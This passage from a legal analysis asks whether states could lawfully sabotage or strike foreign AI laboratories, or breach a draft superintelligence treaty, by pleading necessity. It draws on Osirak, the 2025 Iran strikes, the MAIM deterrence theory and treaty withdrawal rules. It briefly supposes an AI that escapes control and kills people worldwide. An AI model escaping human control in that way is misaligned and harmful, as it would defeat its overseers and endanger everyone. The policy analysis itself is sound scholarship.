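Belgium is a rare example of a government relying on necessity to justify military action. In 1960 it sent paratroopers into the newly independent Congo, saying that it had to protect Belgians and other people there. In 1999 it told the International Court of Justice that necessity could justify NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia if its other arguments failed. The Court later found that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the argument. Both claims were about people already in danger, so they offer little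 support for attacking an AI laboratory because of what it may build.

### Osirak and the strikes on Iran

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents for an attack on an AI programme, because in both cases the attacker fears what a rival may soon have. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israel said Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Israel told the Security Council that the raid was "an elementary act of self-preservation" and an exercise of its right of self-defence, but it did not plead necessity.

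The Security Council, including Israel's ally the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The vote is strong evidence that states did not accept an attack on a facility years before it could have produced a weapon.

The raid may also have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, argued in 2011 that it led Saddam Hussein to commit himself to a secret weapons programme, though others think it gained valuable time. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the attack removed a reactor but increased the underlying danger, which would make it hard to claim that it safeguarded an essential interest. A strike on a data centre could similarly persuade a government to hide its next project and give it to the army.

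On 13 June 2025 Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders. It again relied on self-defence, and described the campaign as part of an existing armed conflict with Iran. The two countries had exchanged direct attacks in 2024. On 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Neither government relied on necessity under Article 25.

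The evidence about Iran was much better than any evidence about superintelligence is likely to be. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had measured more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Yet the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Many lawyers therefore doubted that an armed attack by Iran was imminent. No agency inspects AI laboratories in this way, and experts do not agree on what inspectors would measure in place of enriched uranium.

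The Security Council condemned the raid on Osirak but not the 2025 strikes. Because the United States can veto any resolution, this is only weak evidence that some governments have become more tolerant of such attacks. A government planning to strike an AI programme would probably follow both precedents and claim self-defence. It would then need to explain how research amounted to an imminent armed attack, without a history of missile exchanges like the one Israel could cite.

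### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage is central to one of the best-known theories of the AI race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage any rival that bids for sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert cyber operations to attacks on data centres. If every government expects it, none should find a bid worthwhile.

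The strategic argument is a prediction about what frightened states will do and a proposal for making the standoff more stable. It is not a theory of when sabotage is lawful, so a government could accept all of it and still owe reparation for an operation it carried out.

Critics doubt that the deterrent would work. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has argued that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a government may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence or when to act. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay, especially if the rival has spread its work over several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that nuclear powers have long lived with unclear thresholds, and that intelligence agencies can learn a good deal about large AI projects. The threat can deter a rival that is not certain sabotage would follow, as long as it thinks the risk is too high.

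That reply may be right about deterrence, but it does not solve the legal problem. A government whose intelligence agency cannot tell whether a rival is six months or six years from superintelligence may still deter that rival, but it would have great difficulty persuading a court that it acted out of necessity.

The theory also depends on threats, and the UN Charter forbids threats of force as well as force itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a declared readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if the use of force would be unlawful. A government that promised to bomb any data centre where a rival came close to superintelligence would therefore probably break the Charter even if it never carried out the threat. The ban does not cover threats of cyber sabotage that would fall short of force, but such threats might still be coercive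 enough to count as intervention.

An announced policy of sabotage would also be hard to reconcile with a plea of necessity. Deterrence works best if the response is predictable, so a government has a reason to say in advance that it will act whenever a rival passes a certain threshold. To plead necessity, however, the government must show that it had no alternative on the particular occasion. A court would want to know whether officials had looked for one or had just carried out the threat to preserve their credibility. The rival could also argue that the threat had led it to hide its research and made inspection impossible.

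Defenders of MAIM could answer that an unlawful threat that prevents a catastrophe is better than a lawful policy that does not. That may be a good moral or strategic argument, and states may well act on it. But governments could achieve much of the same effect lawfully by agreeing in advance on a limit and on what each could do if the other crossed it. A state that has validly consented to a particular act cannot complain of it if the act stays within the consent and breaches no peremptory norm.

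## Breaking or enforcing a treaty that limits AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of AI. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The researchers accept that governments lack the political will to adopt it, but it is detailed enough to show how a plea of necessity might work if states had a treaty limiting AI.

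### Limits, inspections and Protective Actions

The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties would also have to ban research that makes training more efficient, because otherwise developers could do more each year within the same limit.

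Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate they would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, but 1,600 hidden H100s could reach it in about a week. Verification therefore depends heavily on finding chips.

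Parties to the draft treaty would use satellites and intelligence services to look for violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. The draft's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it.

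Under Article XII, a party may take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions" to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence in violation of the limits, if there is credible evidence that they are doing so or imminently intend to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement of what it is targeting and when it will stop.

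Article XII is closer to the emergency clause in Argentina's investment treaty than to Article 25, because it permits the act instead of excusing a breach. It is also easier to satisfy than Article 25, because it requires credible evidence rather than a clearly established peril and does not exclude a state that contributed to the danger. The draft bases these powers on self-defence, including "pre-emptive actions", but the UN Charter's limits on force would still apply.

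### What governments proposed in 2026

Governments' own proposals were much weaker. On 21 September, 20 countries and the European Union called for common safety standards and asked UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* in The Indian Express.

In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57 (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026), over American and European objections. Russia proposed it with Belarus, North Korea and others. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft leaves out military uses and warns against a few states and companies monopolising AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

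Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating a set of rules, but only for weapons that can kill without human control. Even that proposal failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the countries at the talks agreed to continue them until 2028.

Some legislators want to go further and ban superintelligence. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* describes a British bill, introduced by the MP Alex Sobel on 8 September, that would ban it at home and require the government to promote an international ban. (Miotti's organisation campaigns for such bans.) In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban, which Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* describes as unlikely to pass Congress. Neither bill would bind another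 country, and none of these initiatives is a treaty text that limits superintelligence.

### A party that secretly resumes training

Suppose the researchers' draft treaty is in force, and one party receives intelligence that its rival is hiding chips. The party tells nobody and restarts its own AI programme on a military base. When inspectors find out, it pleads necessity.

A court would first ask whether the treaty allows a plea of necessity, because Article 25(2)(a) excludes the plea for obligations that states designed for situations of peril. The draft treaty's obligations seem to be of this kind. Its parties declare their alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they accept inspections because they expect to suspect each other. If suspicion of a rival excused a breach, the treaty would stop working in the situation it was written for.

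The draft also contains its own exceptions. A party must normally give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, but it may move them at once for safety or security reasons and report the move as soon as practicable. The draft has no similar exception for prohibited training. A court could infer that the drafters considered emergencies and chose not to make an exception for training.

The government would answer that the treaty never mentions necessity and that no state agrees to its own destruction. But the draft deals with threats to a state's vital interests by letting the state withdraw openly. The better view is that the limits on training exclude necessity. Minor duties might not, so a party could perhaps still plead necessity if an earthquake delayed its quarterly register of chips. A real treaty should settle the matter by expressly excluding the plea.

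Even if a court considered the other conditions, the government would probably lose. The limits are deliberately cautious, so the rival's cheating is not in itself a grave peril. Training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would break the agreement, for example, but developers had already used more than that by 2025 without catastrophe.

The government also had lawful options. Under the draft, it could have demanded an explanation within five days and then asked for an inspection. If the rival had vetoed the inspection, the government's suspicions would look much more reasonable. Even then, the government's own secret programme would not stop the rival's. It had also signed a treaty stating that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, so it could hardly claim that building superintelligence was a way to protect itself.

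The government might do better to defend its programme as a countermeasure, since the rival broke the treaty first. However, a state must normally call on the other side to comply before it takes countermeasures, which is hard to combine with secrecy. A countermeasure against one party also does not excuse breaching duties owed to the others.

### Lawful ways out

A party that no longer trusts the agreement can openly stop performing it in several ways. The table compares these with necessity, taking the general rules from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

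| Route | What the state needs | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | A decision that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests" | Three months' notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 12 under the AI draft |
| Material breach | Another party's repudiation of the treaty, or its violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose | Notice, normally with three months for objections, or less in special urgency |
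| Fundamental change of circumstances | An unforeseen change that removes an essential basis of its consent and radically transforms its remaining obligations | The same as for material breach |
| Necessity | Every condition of Article 25 | No fixed notice, but the duty revives when the emergency ends |

The withdrawal clause is by far the easiest to satisfy, because the state itself decides whether events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea relied on the clause in Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended it a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it cited American threats and declared that it was leaving immediately, because only one day of the notice period remained.

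The other parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid. Even if it was, North Korea would remain responsible for breaches it committed before it left. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, these did not stop the programme.

Their draft therefore makes withdrawal much harder. During the 12 months, the departing state must hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This goes beyond the precedents they found. A state that wanted to race would gain little from leaving lawfully, so it might prefer to cheat or refuse to join.

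Suspension for material breach suits a state whose rival is cheating. In a treaty with many parties, any party may suspend its own performance if one party's breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and an AI treaty would be similar. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. It did not have to prove a grave and imminent peril to leave.

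A state can end or suspend a treaty too early. In the Danube case, Hungary ended its treaty in May 1992 because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The International Court of Justice called this premature because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October. A state could make the same mistake by suspending an AI treaty when a rival had only drawn up plans for a secret data centre. Under the draft, it could act once the rival had failed to declare the chips, without waiting for the rival to train an AI on them.

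A fundamental change of circumstances is the least promising argument. Hungary also made it, and the Court said that advances in environmental knowledge had not been completely unforeseen. States negotiating an AI treaty would certainly foresee technical progress. The draft allows a technical body to propose new training limits for that reason.

### Stopping another country's project

A government could also plead necessity for an act that stops a dangerous project. Suppose it believes a foreign laboratory is about to build an AI that will escape control and kill people everywhere. The government's coastguard boards a freighter on the high seas and impounds the chips the laboratory still needs. The boarding breaches a duty to the state whose flag the ship flies.

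This plea is stronger than the racer's in several ways. Human survival is an essential interest of the international community, and the government does not have to argue that its own supremacy would protect anyone. The flag state loses very little, and the government can return the chips or pay for them. Cutting off electricity that the government had promised to sell could do more harm, because hospitals might lose power along with the laboratory. If the government has no advanced AI programme of its own, it has probably not contributed to the danger.

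A lower standard of proof would also help this government much more than it would help a racer. Impounding a cargo of chips might provoke retaliation, but it creates no danger comparable to the racer's own AI.

Even so, the plea would most likely fail under the present law for lack of proof. Scher and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A 10 per cent chance is far from "certain and inevitable", and the survey does not measure the danger from this particular laboratory.

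The researchers' treaty limits computing power because nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before it is trained. This uncertainty is a good reason to have a treaty, but it also makes it very hard for a state to prove that an untrained system will cause a catastrophe. The state would need more specific evidence, such as the laboratory's own test results or a record of earlier systems escaping.

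The government may also have had alternatives. It could have warned the laboratory's government, shown its evidence to other states or asked the flag state for permission to board. Flag states often give such permission when a coastguard suspects drug smuggling. If the flag state had refused and the ship was hours from port, the plea would be much better. (The duty to regulate AI that Druzin and colleagues defend would fall on the laboratory's own government and would not by itself let other states enforce it.)

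It is also doubtful that stopping one project would protect anybody. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If several laboratories are close to superintelligence, impounding one cargo may only change which of them builds it first. If a treaty had already halted the others, stopping the last one would be much more useful, but the treaty would also give the government more lawful remedies to try first.

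Some supporters of a ban would go much further than impounding chips. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that military force may be required against a state determined to proceed, and cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The United States did not plead necessity for those strikes. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that a clear warning from the major powers would probably deter even a leader who did not believe in the danger. If that is right, a state should give the warning before it breaks any obligation.

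### Parties and non-parties

Under the draft, parties agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate. A party therefore could not easily complain if another party sabotaged its illegal data centre, as long as the operation met the conditions of Article XII. The saboteur would rely on the other party's consent, so it would not need the necessity defence.

It is less certain that states can consent to military strikes years in advance. The International Law Commission accepts that consent can matter in applying some peremptory norms, and gives the example of a state that allows foreign troops on its territory for a lawful purpose. But states cannot change what counts as aggression by agreeing to call it something else, and obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties. In 1960 Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each "take action"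 to restore its constitutional settlement. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, and lawyers still disagree about whether the clause allowed force. A government bombed under Article XII would surely argue that its consent did not cover the attack, or that it had withdrawn that consent.

Article XII also covers states that never joined the treaty, but a treaty cannot take away a state's rights without its consent. The parties may promise not to criticise each other for sabotaging a non-party's laboratory, but the non-party can still complain. The parties may also refuse to sell it chips, subject to trade law. To do more, they would need a separate legal basis, such as necessity or a Security Council decision, which can bind non-parties. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, but any permanent member could veto a similar measure on AI.

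A state that has withdrawn falls between a party and a non-party, because the draft keeps it subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Treaties can provide that some duties survive withdrawal, so the clause has some legal basis. But it would be hard to persuade a court that a state had agreed in 2030 to an air strike in 2045, long after it left.

A government can also accept some of a treaty's measures without joining it. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

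### Abuse by both sides

A flexible necessity defence could help both states that break the treaty and states that enforce it. China might restart training because it believed that the United States had a hidden data centre, and the United States might then seize Chinese chips because China had restarted. Each would cite intelligence that the other could not examine, and a court that accepted sincere suspicion as grounds for necessity would have to excuse both.

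The usual reply is that requiring strict proof and review by others prevents this. Strict proof does help, since neither government could rely on suspicion alone, but a government that was right and could not reveal its sources would also lose. That seems acceptable when the government can leave the treaty openly or suspend it, but less so when it is trying to stop an imminent catastrophe.

Review is the weaker part of the reply, at least in this draft. The Executive Council is supposed to examine every Protective Action, but it appears to need consensus to find a violation, so the United States could block a finding against its own action. The draft also gives no court jurisdiction over such disputes, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages its parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice.

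Negotiators could fix much of this by denying a vote to the state under suspicion, letting inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, and having states accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The Court would be too slow to stop a training run, since the Danube case took four years after the two states agreed to submit it. But inspectors could establish the facts within days, and judges could decide later who was responsible. The public statement that Article XII requires would help the judges, because a government would have to commit to its reasons and its conditions for stopping before it knew how events would turn out.
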